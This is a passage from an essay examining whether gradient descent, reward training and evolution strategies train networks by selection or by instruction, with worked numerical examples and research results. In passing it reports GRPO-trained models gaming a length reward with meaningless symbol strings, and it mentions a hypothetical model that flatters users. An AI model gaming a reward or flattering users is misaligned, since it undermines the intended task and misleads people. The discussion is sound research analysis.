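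Gradient descent is blind in this sense, and each step may fail. But a process of selection must be able to reject the steps that fail, and plain gradient descent keeps the weight of −1.4. Some optimisers try several step lengths and keep one that lowers the loss enough. This adds a small amount of selection over the length of the step, but the gradient has already supplied the direction.

Selectionists can also point to history, but history is a poor reason to doubt that backpropagation instructs, because engineers wrote the mechanism and can inspect every calculation. A passage in Cziko's chapter *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection* observes that instructive theories have usually come first and then given way to selective ones, as happened with Lamarck's theory and with antibodies, and suggests that the same could happen with learning. This pattern may be a good reason to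 doubt instructive theories of the brain, since nobody knows the brain's full mechanism.

### Choosing among training runs

Much selection happens around the training run, in Nielson and Elton's outer loop, where developers choose loss functions and architectures (arrangements of a network's layers) by trial. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, during a run and may use the one that does best on examples held back from training. If three checkpoints have losses of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 on those examples, the developers keep the second, even though the third has had more training. This meets Darden and Cain's definition of selection, because the checkpoints exist before the test, differ from one another, and are kept or discarded because of those differences.

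Over several years, the development of architectures also comes close to meeting Lewontin's conditions. Laboratories copy an architecture that has worked, change some details, and then copy the most successful versions. The changes are rarely blind, because engineers usually have some reason to expect an improvement, so this is more like breeding than evolution in the wild.

Developers' choices about which trained model to release can affect traits that the loss doesn't measure. Suppose two training runs end with the same loss, but one model flatters its users more than the other. If the developers release the less flattering model, they have selected for less flattery, although no gradient step was aimed at it.

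Developers can choose only among the models that training has produced. Geiping and colleagues trained an image classifier with ordinary SGD for 117,000 steps. A developer who made ten such runs and kept the best model would have selected once, after 1.17 million gradient steps. Universal selection theory can help explain why the developer used gradient descent and why one of the ten models was kept, but that doesn't make the gradient steps a form of selection.

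## What a differentiable loss tells the learner that a reward does not

A model receives the correct answer in labelled training, but only a score for its own answer in reward training. In *Evaluative Feedback*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto call the correct answer instructive feedback and the score evaluative feedback.

Suppose a learner has 100 possible actions and picks number 32. Evaluative feedback might be a score of 7.2, which means little until the learner has tried other actions and seen their scores. Instructive feedback would identify number 67 as the correct action, whichever one the learner had picked. Sutton and Barto call learning from scores "learning by selection", because the learner has to try actions and keep the ones that do best. A network given instructive feedback doesn't have to search for the right action, though it may still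 have to search for good weights.

When there are only two actions, a score can be almost as informative as instruction. If the two-answer model gives B and earns nothing, a learner that knew exactly one answer was right could infer that the right answer was A. But this inference fails when success depends partly on chance. If one action succeeds 10% of the time and the other 20%, a learner that treats each failure as evidence that the other action was correct will keep switching. In Sutton and Barto's simulations, such a learner chose the better action only slightly more than half the time.

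### Three ways to use feedback

A loss is differentiable if it has a slope, meaning that a small change in the output changes the loss by a small and calculable amount. A black-box score comes without a slope. Training procedures differ in which of these they use and in what they vary at random:

| Procedure | What it receives | What it tries out | How it finds the change to each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
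| Labelled training | the correct output and a differentiable loss | nothing | backpropagation from the loss |
| Reward training | a black-box score for an output | outputs | backpropagation from the output's probability |
| Weight perturbation | a black-box score for a whole network | sets of weights | comparing the scores of altered copies |

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a factual question and then, in a separate run, say whether it knows the answer. If it says yes, it scores 2 if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If it says no, it scores 1. They argue that backpropagation can't compute a gradient across separate runs, so they use weight perturbation, which means adding random noise to copies of the weights and scoring each copy.

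The score itself doesn't force them to do this. REINFORCE could treat the two answers as one long output and make both more likely when the joint score is high. A procedure's place in the table therefore depends on both what feedback is available and how the procedure uses it.

### Trying outputs, calculating weights

Reward training uses trial and error to find outputs, but it calculates the changes to the weights. When the two-answer model draws A and gets a reward of 1, REINFORCE makes the same change as the labelled step, so the model's own answer serves as a label when it succeeds.

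This explains how the average reward step compares with the labelled step. If only A earns a reward, the expected reward is A's probability, p, while the labelled loss is −log p. The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so:

gradient of expected reward = −p × gradient of the labelled loss

| Probability of A | Labelled change to A's score | Average reward-training change | Average tries until the first A |
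|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

As the model gets worse, the update from a labelled example grows, while the average update from reward training shrinks almost to zero. GRPO takes larger steps when successes are rare, but if A has a probability of 0.001, 99% of groups of ten answers will not contain it.

The problem is worse for long outputs. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, it will write the whole answer about once in a million tries. A labelled example would give a useful slope at all 20 tokens straight away. The comparison is a little unfair to reward training, because many different texts may earn the reward, whereas a label usually supplies one. A large advantage of reward training is that nobody has to know the answer in advance, as long as somebody or something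 can check it.

On the first level, reward training fits both selection and operant conditioning reasonably well, since the model tries outputs without being told which will succeed. On the second level, it is instruction, just as labelled training is.

### Differentiating through a random choice

A reward step is also less reliable than a step that uses the slope of the score. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates this with simple functions such as x². Suppose a program draws x from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and needs to know how fast the average of x² rises with θ. The average is θ² + 1, so the slope is 2θ, or 2 when θ is 1. A program that can't do this algebra can estimate the slope from random draws in two ways:

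pathwise estimate = 2x

score-function estimate = x² × (x − θ)

The pathwise method differentiates through the draw. It treats x as θ plus noise, so that x rises one for one with θ, and then uses the slope of x², which is 2x. The score-function method uses only the value of x², which it multiplies by x − θ, the slope of the draw's log-probability. REINFORCE is a score-function method with the reward in place of x².

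| Noise | x | x² | Pathwise estimate | Score-function estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 18 |

Over many draws both estimates average 2, but the pathwise estimate has a variance of 4 and the score-function estimate has a variance of 30. The score-function method therefore needs 7.5 times as many draws to be equally precise. Subtracting a baseline of 2, the average of x², lowers its variance to 18, and the best constant baseline lowers it to 14.

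The pathwise method can do worse than the score-function method. If a function changes very sharply, its slope at one point is a poor guide to its average slope, and the paper shows that the pathwise estimate can then have the higher variance. In the extreme case of an all-or-nothing reward, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so the pathwise method provides no learning signal, while the score-function method still works.

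### A reward model is differentiable but works as a black box

The reward models that developers train on human preferences are neural networks, so they are differentiable. But the standard methods, including PPO and GRPO, use only the reward model's score. They don't pass its gradients back into the language model, although developers do this with a labelled loss.

This is because a language model's output is a choice among separate tokens. In the x² example, a small increase in θ moves x by the same small amount, but for any given random draw, a small increase in A's score either leaves the model's answer at B or switches it to A. One can still calculate how the reward would change if the numbers representing a token shifted slightly, but the shifted numbers usually don't correspond to any token. Pixel values can vary smoothly, so developers can train an image generator by passing slopes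 back through a reward model.

The same reward model can therefore be a black box for one system and supply gradients to another. Using it to train a language model counts as reward training, even though the reward model itself learned from labelled comparisons.

Preference data can also yield more than one number per answer. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how direct preference optimization turns comparisons between pairs of answers into a reward for each token. It also raises the question of what these finer rewards add if the reward model and the language model started from the same weights and learned from the same data.

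### One backward pass instead of a million trials

By the chain rule, the slope for a weight is the weight's input multiplied by the slope for the output it feeds. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but 2,000 numbers are enough to calculate all their slopes.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, counts the operations. Running this layer forward takes about a million multiplications, and the backward pass takes about two million. Nudging each weight separately and rerunning the layer each time would take a trillion.

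A cheaper kind of trial changes all the weights at random and measures the loss once. But then a single number has to do for a million changes, some of which helped and some of which did harm. Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated what this costs. In their task, a one-layer network with N inputs and M outputs learns to imitate another network of the same size. They compared gradient descent with two kinds of trial. Weight perturbation adds noise to every weight. Node perturbation adds noise only to the outputs and uses the known inputs to work out the changes to the weights. Each method used its best learning rate:

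| Method | Numbers varied at random | Share of the error removed per step | Steps to remove about 63% of the error, with N = 20 and M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | none | 1/N | 20 |
| Node perturbation | M | 1/(M × N) | 500 |
| Weight perturbation | M × N | 1/(M × N²) | 10,000 |

The formulas are approximations for large networks and omit a small error that the perturbation methods never remove. Simulations of a network with 20 inputs and 25 outputs agreed with the theory.

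Node perturbation resembles reward training, since both try different outputs and then calculate how to change the weights. In this example, trying outputs is 25 times slower than following the gradient, and trying weights is 20 times slower than that. Werfel and colleagues explain that only one component of a random change lies along the gradient. The rest is noise that has to average out over many trials, and the noise increases with the number of outputs or weights being varied.

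If the learning rate is very small, all three methods learn equally fast. This agrees with Whitelam and colleagues, who found that mutation and selection follow gradient descent on average. The methods differ at higher learning rates. In a two-layer network with ten units per layer, they matched at a learning rate of 0.0004. At 0.004, weight perturbation no longer reached a low error, and at 0.04, node perturbation failed too.

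These results are close to the worst case, in which every direction matters equally. Perturbation can do much better when only a few directions matter. According to the 2005 journal version, the results also depend on the inputs and the task, and node perturbation can rival gradient descent when a network has few outputs.

### How much can one reward teach?

A REINFORCE update is a direction multiplied by a number, the advantage. The direction comes from the model's own output and doesn't depend on the reward, so the update can't contain more information about what earns rewards than the advantage does. Schulman and colleagues conclude that policy gradient methods learn roughly one bit per episode (one complete answer and its reward).

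A reward of 0 or 1 can supply at most one bit, and it does so only when success and failure are equally likely. The two-answer model gets at most 0.72 bits from a reward when A has a probability of 0.2, and about 0.01 bits when A has a probability of 0.001. By contrast, Schulman and colleagues estimate that labelled text contains around one bit per token, so an answer of several thousand tokens could supply several thousand bits. They note that memorising the text requires this much information, and that learning something general from it requires less.

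DeepSeek's R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million answers, which by this estimate gave it at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte. If reward training supplies so little information, a model should be able to store it in few adjustable weights. Schulman and colleagues tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. In one experiment, a model with eight billion weights learned from about 320,000 scored answers to mathematics problems. Training only three million added weights worked as well as training the whole model. In training on labelled examples, however, small LoRAs fell behind full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

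The result fits the estimate well but doesn't prove it. The model could already do most of the mathematics, which might also explain why a few added weights were enough. The estimate applies to policy gradient methods with a single reward at the end of each episode. As Schulman and colleagues point out, a learner that also predicted its observations could learn much more from each episode.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of reward training puzzling for this reason. The answer may be partly that a small amount of information can change behaviour a lot. One bit is enough to settle whether a model should answer in English or in French, which changes nearly every word it writes.

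### Feedback on every token

Developers can get more from each answer by asking a stronger model to judge it token by token. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. In the simplest version:

advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the advantage is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. According to *RLCSD* (2026), this update is equivalent to REINFORCE with a separate reward for each token.

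In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The correct answer is zero because the ice melts. The teacher's heaviest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong answer at the end gets almost no penalty, because it follows predictably from what came before. A single final reward would have penalised every token equally.

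Thinking Machines Lab also compared the two kinds of feedback directly. The lab trained a model with eight billion weights on mathematics for 70 steps using rewards, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten steps. It could also learn from shorter answers and smaller batches, so the lab estimates that the copy needed 50 to 100 times less computation than the reward training. This is a fair test of the feedback because both models started from the same weights and reached the same level.

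Alibaba reported a similar result for its Qwen3 models. Reward training raised a small model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from about 55% to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In both comparisons, however, someone had to train the teacher first.

In the lab's version, the teacher scores only the tokens the student chose, so the feedback is still evaluative, and the gain comes from having more of it. In *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026) use the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, including those the student didn't choose, which is closer to instruction. They point out that a teacher's preferences may not match what is correct, so their method checks whether the answers the teacher prefers are also the ones that pass an automatic test.

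Suppose a reference model gives a token a probability of 0.2, the teacher gives it 0.4, and there is only one alternative token. If the teacher's preferences have a correlation of 0.5 with the check, the student's target might be 0.52, which is higher than the teacher's 0.4. If the correlation is −0.5, the target would be 0.29. The method that sets targets this way beat ordinary on-policy distillation across eight mathematics benchmarks.

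A model can act as its own teacher if the feedback includes an explanation. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model attempts a programming problem, reads the error message, and recalculates the probability each token of its attempt should have had. In scientific reasoning, tool use and competitive programming, training towards these revised probabilities worked better than training on the final reward alone.

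But more feedback isn't always better. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examined this kind of self-teaching on programming tasks. In 45% to 71% of cases, the token on which teacher and student disagreed most had nothing to do with the program's logic, and was often part of a comment. That token was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that a teacher with a higher score may still fail to help if it reasons too differently from the student, or if it has no abilities beyond those the student has already met in training.

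Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, find that a single final reward is most useful for a model that can discover better behaviour by exploring, and that token-by-token feedback is better for passing that behaviour on to a smaller model. Thinking Machines Lab's experiment followed the same order. The teacher first learned by trial and error in 70 steps, and the copy could then learn in ten steps only what the teacher had found.

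## Experiments that train networks by mutation and selection

If backpropagation already trains networks by selection, replacing it with explicit mutation and selection should change the cost of training but little else. Researchers have now tried this on language models with billions of weights. Most of them use evolution strategies, which train a single parent network as follows:

1. Make a set of mutants by adding small random numbers to all the parent's weights.
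2. Score each mutant on the task.
3. Standardise the scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. Update the parent by this rule:

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (standardised score × mutation)

Suppose the breeder applies this to the four coin-toss mutants of the two-answer model, giving higher scores to lower losses. The mutant that most favours A has a standardised score of about 1.4, its opposite about −1.4, and the other two about 0. Multiplying a mutation by a negative number reverses it, so the worst mutant moves the parent toward A as much as the best one does, whereas it contributed nothing when the breeder discarded it.

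Whether this method is Darwinian is debatable. Apart from the division by the standard deviation, the average in the rule is the covariance of score and mutation, which is how the Price equation measures selection. If the mutants reproduced in proportion to their scores, the population's average weights would move in the same direction. But no mutant survives or leaves offspring, and the next parent is an untested blend of all the mutations. The method is selection in the loose sense that variants affect the outcome according to how well they do, but it doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions.

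### Early results

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) credits Tim Salimans and colleagues with first scaling evolution strategies to deep networks, in 2017. The method did about as well as reinforcement learning on games and control tasks, but needed more data. Later that year, Xingwen Zhang, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley used it to train a network with about three million weights to recognise handwritten digits. According to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), the method's progress per step could match backpropagation's if the population was large enough.

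The match in performance didn't require updates that closely followed the gradient. For a score that rises at a constant slope, Dailey and colleagues' formulas imply that the update's correlation with the true gradient is about √(N ÷ (N + d)), where N is the number of mutants and d is the number of weights. With 10,000 mutants and three million weights, the correlation is only 0.06.

In 2018 Joel Lehman and colleagues found that networks trained by evolution strategies coped better with random changes to their weights than networks trained by a method that estimates slopes by changing the weights very slightly. Evolution strategies raise the average score of the mutants, not the score of the parent alone. Suppose a parent on a narrow peak scores 100 but its mutants average 40, while on a broad plateau a parent and its mutants all score 80. Following the slope can lead to the peak, whereas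 evolution strategies with large enough mutations favour the plateau. Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest".

How much an evolution strategy's updates differ from gradient descent depends on the size of the mutations. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the expected update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters d grows, provided the mutation size shrinks faster than 1/√d.

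### Language models

Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to train every weight in models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, with 30 mutants per step. Earlier studies had used far more mutants on much smaller networks. The main test was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3 and a target of 950, it can answer 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each mutant gave its most probable answer, so differences in score came only from the weights.

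| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

All the methods evaluated the same number of training questions. In most cases, evolution strategies matched the reinforcement-learning scores after less than a fifth of them.

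In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one. When the penalty for departing from the original model was weak or absent, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with evolution strategies never did, even without a penalty. Average reward also varied less across four runs with evolution strategies (standard deviation 0.004 to 0.008) than with GRPO (0.038 to 0.062).

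Qiu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is more likely to find such a trick by chance because it makes a random choice at every token. They add that a trick earns less reward under evolution strategies if small changes to the weights break it. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and one simple reward, and a stronger penalty also stopped GRPO from cheating.

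Later studies have not reproduced the large advantage of evolution strategies on Countdown. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of the same models. With the smaller Llama model, evolution strategies scored 15.2%, close to the earlier figure, but GRPO scored 37.6%, up from 13.0%. With the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, evolution strategies scored 53.0% and GRPO 56.4%. GRPO led in seven of their eight comparisons, usually by a few points. The original gap was therefore probably due in large part to weak reinforcement-learning runs. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found evolution strategies slightly ahead on all four of their tasks when they trained for 300 steps, with 78.6% against 74.5% on Countdown.

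The methods also look similar when a model gets several attempts at each problem. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) claims that evolution strategies let a model solve a broader range of problems. But in one of its tests, the average chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeded was 89.3% after training with evolution strategies, 89.0% after training with GRPO and 89.6% before either.

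Evolution strategies can use less memory than reinforcement learning because they need no backward pass. Sarkar and colleagues also reduced the computation by simplifying the mutations. A full mutation of a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million random numbers. They instead multiply each number in one list of 1,000 random numbers by each number in another, which gives a million changes from 2,000 random numbers and lets a processor test many mutants at once. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that this shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the sampling variance in a layer 4,096 units wide. Given the same hardware and time, Sarkar and colleagues' method reached 35% on Countdown with a 1.5-billion-weight model, compared with 23% for GRPO.

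### Why 30 mutants can be enough

A random mutation of a model with billions of weights is almost at right angles to the direction of improvement. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that this makes plain evolution strategies ineffective and unstable at that scale, and proposes searching a small set of useful directions instead. Dailey and colleagues agree about the angle, and estimate that an update moves a seven-billion-weight model about 15,000 units sideways for every unit it moves in the direction of improvement.

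But sideways movement does harm only if it lowers the score. If the mutations are small and the scores exact, Dailey and colleagues' model gives roughly:

expected gain = step size × slope − step size² × total curvature ÷ (2 × number of mutants)

The total curvature is the sum of how sharply the score bends downward in each direction. Suppose the slope is 1, the step size is 0.1, and the score has a curvature of 1 in each of 100 directions and is flat in all the others. With 30 mutants, the expected gain is 0.083. If the score curves in 1,000 directions instead, 30 mutants give an expected loss of 0.067, and it takes 300 to get the gain back. Adding a billion flat directions would not change these results.

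The number of mutants needed therefore depends on how many directions matter, not on how many weights there are. Werfel and colleagues calculated that perturbing weights was hundreds of times slower than following the gradient, but they assumed that every direction mattered equally. Hoy and colleagues cite evidence that only a few directions matter much when developers further train a pretrained model. When Dailey and colleagues tested a seven-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles, the gain per step stopped growing at about 30 mutants.

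The kind of score matters too. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that a single pair of mutants has worked with a finely graded score, while pass-or-fail rewards seemed to need about 30. It attributes failures in very small populations to the standardising step. With two mutants, the standardised scores are always 1 and −1, however large or small the gap between the raw scores.

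### Progress when every mutant is worse

Dailey and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Qiu, found that a parent can keep improving even when all its mutants score lower than it does. This happened for long stretches of training on Countdown and Sudoku, and in a small network that learned to recognise digits.

A parent can improve even when all its mutants score worse than it does, because a large mutation does damage in almost any direction but does less if it points uphill. Suppose every full-sized mutation loses 10 points because of its length and gains or loses another 2 because of its direction. The mutants then score 8 or 12 points below the parent. The damage from length grows with the square of the length, while the effect of direction grows only in proportion to it. Moving the parent a tenth as far in the better direction therefore gains 0.2 points and loses 0.1, a net improvement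 of 0.1.

Smaller mutations did produce some mutants that beat their parent, but training with them was slower because irregularities in the scores hid the small differences between directions. The model also improved less when Dailey and colleagues followed only the best of 30 mutations, shrunk to the length of a normal update, than when they used the weighted average.

Evolution strategies differ most clearly from ordinary selection in that they can improve a network even when every mutant is worse than its parent. If selection kept the better of the parent and its best mutant, training would stop at that point. Dailey and colleagues describe their finding as a new paradigm, distinct from both gradient descent and other evolutionary methods, but in their model the useful part of an update is measured by how far it moves along the gradient. It seems simpler to say that the mutants are measurements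 of the gradient, which can be useful even if the mutants perform badly.

### What pretraining makes possible

Small populations work much worse when a network starts from random weights. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with populations of 2 to 1,048,576, and the smallest did much worse than larger ones. With a large enough population, the model predicted text better than a transformer trained by backpropagation (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58), but the largest population used about 180 times as many processor-hours. The two networks also had different designs, and the transformer was trained with plain SGD, which developers rarely use for transformers, so the better score is only weak evidence about the two methods in general.

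Random guessing can work as a training method once a model has been pretrained. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 copies of a model, each with random changes to its weights, then kept the 50 best and combined their answers by vote. They did this in a single round, so no copy was built on an earlier improvement. With the same amount of training computation, this method matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies in most of their tests. On Countdown, a model with seven billion weights reached 70% in 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors.

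Voting accounts for much of this. The single best guess did substantially worse than 50 guesses voting together, and the other methods also improved when they used voting. Some of the gain was also superficial. On school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of one model's final accuracy came from putting answers in the expected format, and 12.3 came from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

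Gan and Isola's method is much closer to Darwinian selection than evolution strategies are, because it generates variants blindly before testing them and keeps the best ones unchanged. But it scored close to zero on models without pretraining and failed to improve a very small pretrained one. Blind selection could improve a model further only after gradient descent had found weights with many good variants nearby.

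### Evolving the starting weights

Selection can also act on the weights a network has before it learns, as evolution acts on the genes that shape a newborn's brain. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a 2026 preprint that eLife published with critical reviews, a Princeton team trained each network in a population by gradient descent and then scored it. The best networks became parents, but their offspring inherited mutated copies of the weights the parents had before training.

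One task was to link things with their properties, such as canaries with flying. After 4,000 generations, the networks still did no better at the task before training, but they learned it in about 148 passes through the data instead of 1,597. This is an example of what biologists call the Baldwin effect, in which the ability to learn affects which inherited traits succeed.

One reviewer asked for a comparison in which networks went through the same cycle of brief training and mutation but without selection. Until someone runs that comparison, we won't know how much of the speed-up came from selection. Another reviewer pointed out that an existing method, MAML, uses gradient descent to find starting weights from which a network learns quickly. The advantage may therefore come from optimizing for the ability to learn, whether by selection or by gradient descent.

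### Similar scores, different weights

Hoy and colleagues compared the weights of models that had learned the same tasks by GRPO and by evolution strategies. In training on Countdown, evolution strategies moved the weights a distance of 87, compared with 1 for GRPO. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, while evolution strategies left 4%, and the two methods' overall changes were nearly at right angles. Even so, models with weights partway between the two trained models did about as well as either.

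Random drift explains nearly all of the extra distance:

distance = step size × √(number of steps × number of weights ÷ number of mutants)

With a step size of 0.00075, 100 steps, four billion weights and 30 mutants, the formula gives a distance of 87. After three more tasks and 300 more steps, it gives 173, which matches the measured distance.

Drift that doesn't affect the new task can still damage old abilities. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment with evolution strategies, performance on Countdown levelled off after about 200 steps, but accuracy on an earlier kind of task kept falling, eventually by about 10%. With GRPO, accuracy on the earlier task stayed steady. Hoy and colleagues found a smaller loss after training on four tasks in a row. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On an instruction-following test,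 however, evolution strategies improved the model and GRPO made it slightly worse.

The trained models do differ in how much they forget, but the difference may largely depend on how much compute is used. The drift shrinks as the number of mutants grows, and by the same formula, about 225,000 mutants per step would reduce it to GRPO's distance of 1. Stopping training earlier also helps, because the drift continues after the model has stopped learning.

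Even an unlimited number of mutants wouldn't remove every difference. The preference for weights that tolerate mutation would remain, because it depends on the size of the mutations. Evolution strategies can also train networks that plain backpropagation can't, such as Sarkar and colleagues' language model, which used only whole numbers for its weights and calculations. When a gradient exists and the mutations are tiny, these differences disappear, and explicit selection uses a lot of computation to estimate what backpropagation calculates directly.

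## Whether training picks out existing behaviour or builds new behaviour

Random guessing improved Gan and Isola's pretrained models because good variants already lay close to the pretrained weights. Gradient descent may also benefit from having good variants nearby. Selection would need useful circuits or answers to exist before training, whereas instruction could build new ones. Researchers have looked for existing circuits in a network's random starting weights, and for existing answers in what a language model produces before reward training.

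### Lottery tickets

Engineers can often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but networks that small are usually hard to train from the start. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found small networks that do train well, using this procedure:

1. Give a network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
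3. Delete a share of the weights, choosing those closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until few weights are left.

Frankle and Carbin called the remaining network a winning ticket if it learned as fast and as accurately as the full one. In a network with 266,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-back examples 38% sooner than the full network. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting values, the small network took 2.5 times as long as the ticket and was half a percentage point less accurate.

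Frankle and Carbin conjectured that SGD "seeks out and trains" a subnetwork that happened to start with good weights, which would make training partly a selection among subnetworks. They didn't test this, because in their experiment they selected the subnetworks themselves, and they needed a finished training run to know which weights to keep. The selected subnetworks weren't already solutions before training, since their weights moved further during training than the other weights did. Their initial weights seem to have been a good starting point for gradient descent.

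The result also has limits. In two deeper networks, the procedure failed at the usual learning rate. Beginning training with smaller steps solved the problem in one network but not the other. In 2019 Frankle, Carbin and two colleagues reported that the procedure worked better in larger networks if the researchers reset the weights to values from shortly after the start of training. In those networks, gradient descent had to adjust the weights before there was a ticket to find. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists efficiency, scale and the lack of agreed experimental settings as open problems.

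A 2020 experiment by Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues is better evidence for selection. They left a large network's random weights unchanged and chose only which connections to keep. The resulting network classified photographs as well as a smaller network with trained weights. Picking out existing structure can therefore be enough to produce a working classifier, but ordinary training also changes the weights.

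### Competing circles

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for competition during training. They trained small networks to do addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 58, then 40 + 30 = 11. Such networks learn to represent the numbers as points on circles. For this range there are 29 possible circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Random starting weights contain a faint trace of every circle, but only three to five circles remain after training.

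Circles with stronger traces at the start were more likely to survive (a correlation of 0.85). A circle survived nearly every time when Ding and colleagues made its trace much stronger than the rest, and rarely when they made it much weaker. The competition depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Without it, all the circles survived, but the network failed on new sums.

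This comes close to Darden and Cain's definition of selection, because the circles already exist, differ in strength, and do better or worse as a result. But "fittest" is misleading, since any of the circles would work equally well for these sums, and the winners were mostly those that started out stronger. The circles also depend on one another, since a single circle couldn't solve the task but three together brought the loss close to zero.

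The gradient also reshapes the competitors, which is a larger problem for the selectionist. A surviving circle starts as a scatter of points, which training moves into a ring. Crick's phrase "group formation" describes this better than "selection" does. The starting weights strongly influence which circles the network will use, but gradient descent forms the circles. Ding and colleagues chose this task because its representations are well understood, and nobody can yet list the rival circuits in a large language model in the same way.

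### Giving the original model more attempts

Answers are easier to count than circuits. To find out whether reward training picks out existing behaviour, researchers can give the original model many attempts at each problem. They use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The two-answer model has a pass@1 of 0.20 and a pass@10 of 0.89. If reward training made A nearly certain, it would have picked out an answer the model could already give.

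Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tracked both kinds of success while training a model with seven billion weights on competition mathematics:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
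| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-attempt success rose a great deal, while success within 256 attempts slowly fell. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 20% of the time, and reward training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to 0%. Its average single-attempt success rises from 20% to 45%, but the share of problems it can solve in 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 50%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the result this way in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*.

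Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures. In one comparison on a 30-problem competition, the original model solved 23 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. When the researchers read the original model's working on 25 very hard school problems, they found at least one valid solution to 24, so its successes weren't just lucky guesses. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions beat the original at every number of attempts. An instructionist would expect this, since the worked solutions brought in information from outside.

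This is good evidence that reward training, as researchers commonly used it in early 2025, mostly made existing solutions more frequent. It also fits the ideal result of reward training with a penalty, which is a reweighting of the original model's outputs. But the drops in performance at 256 attempts were fairly small, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change this result.

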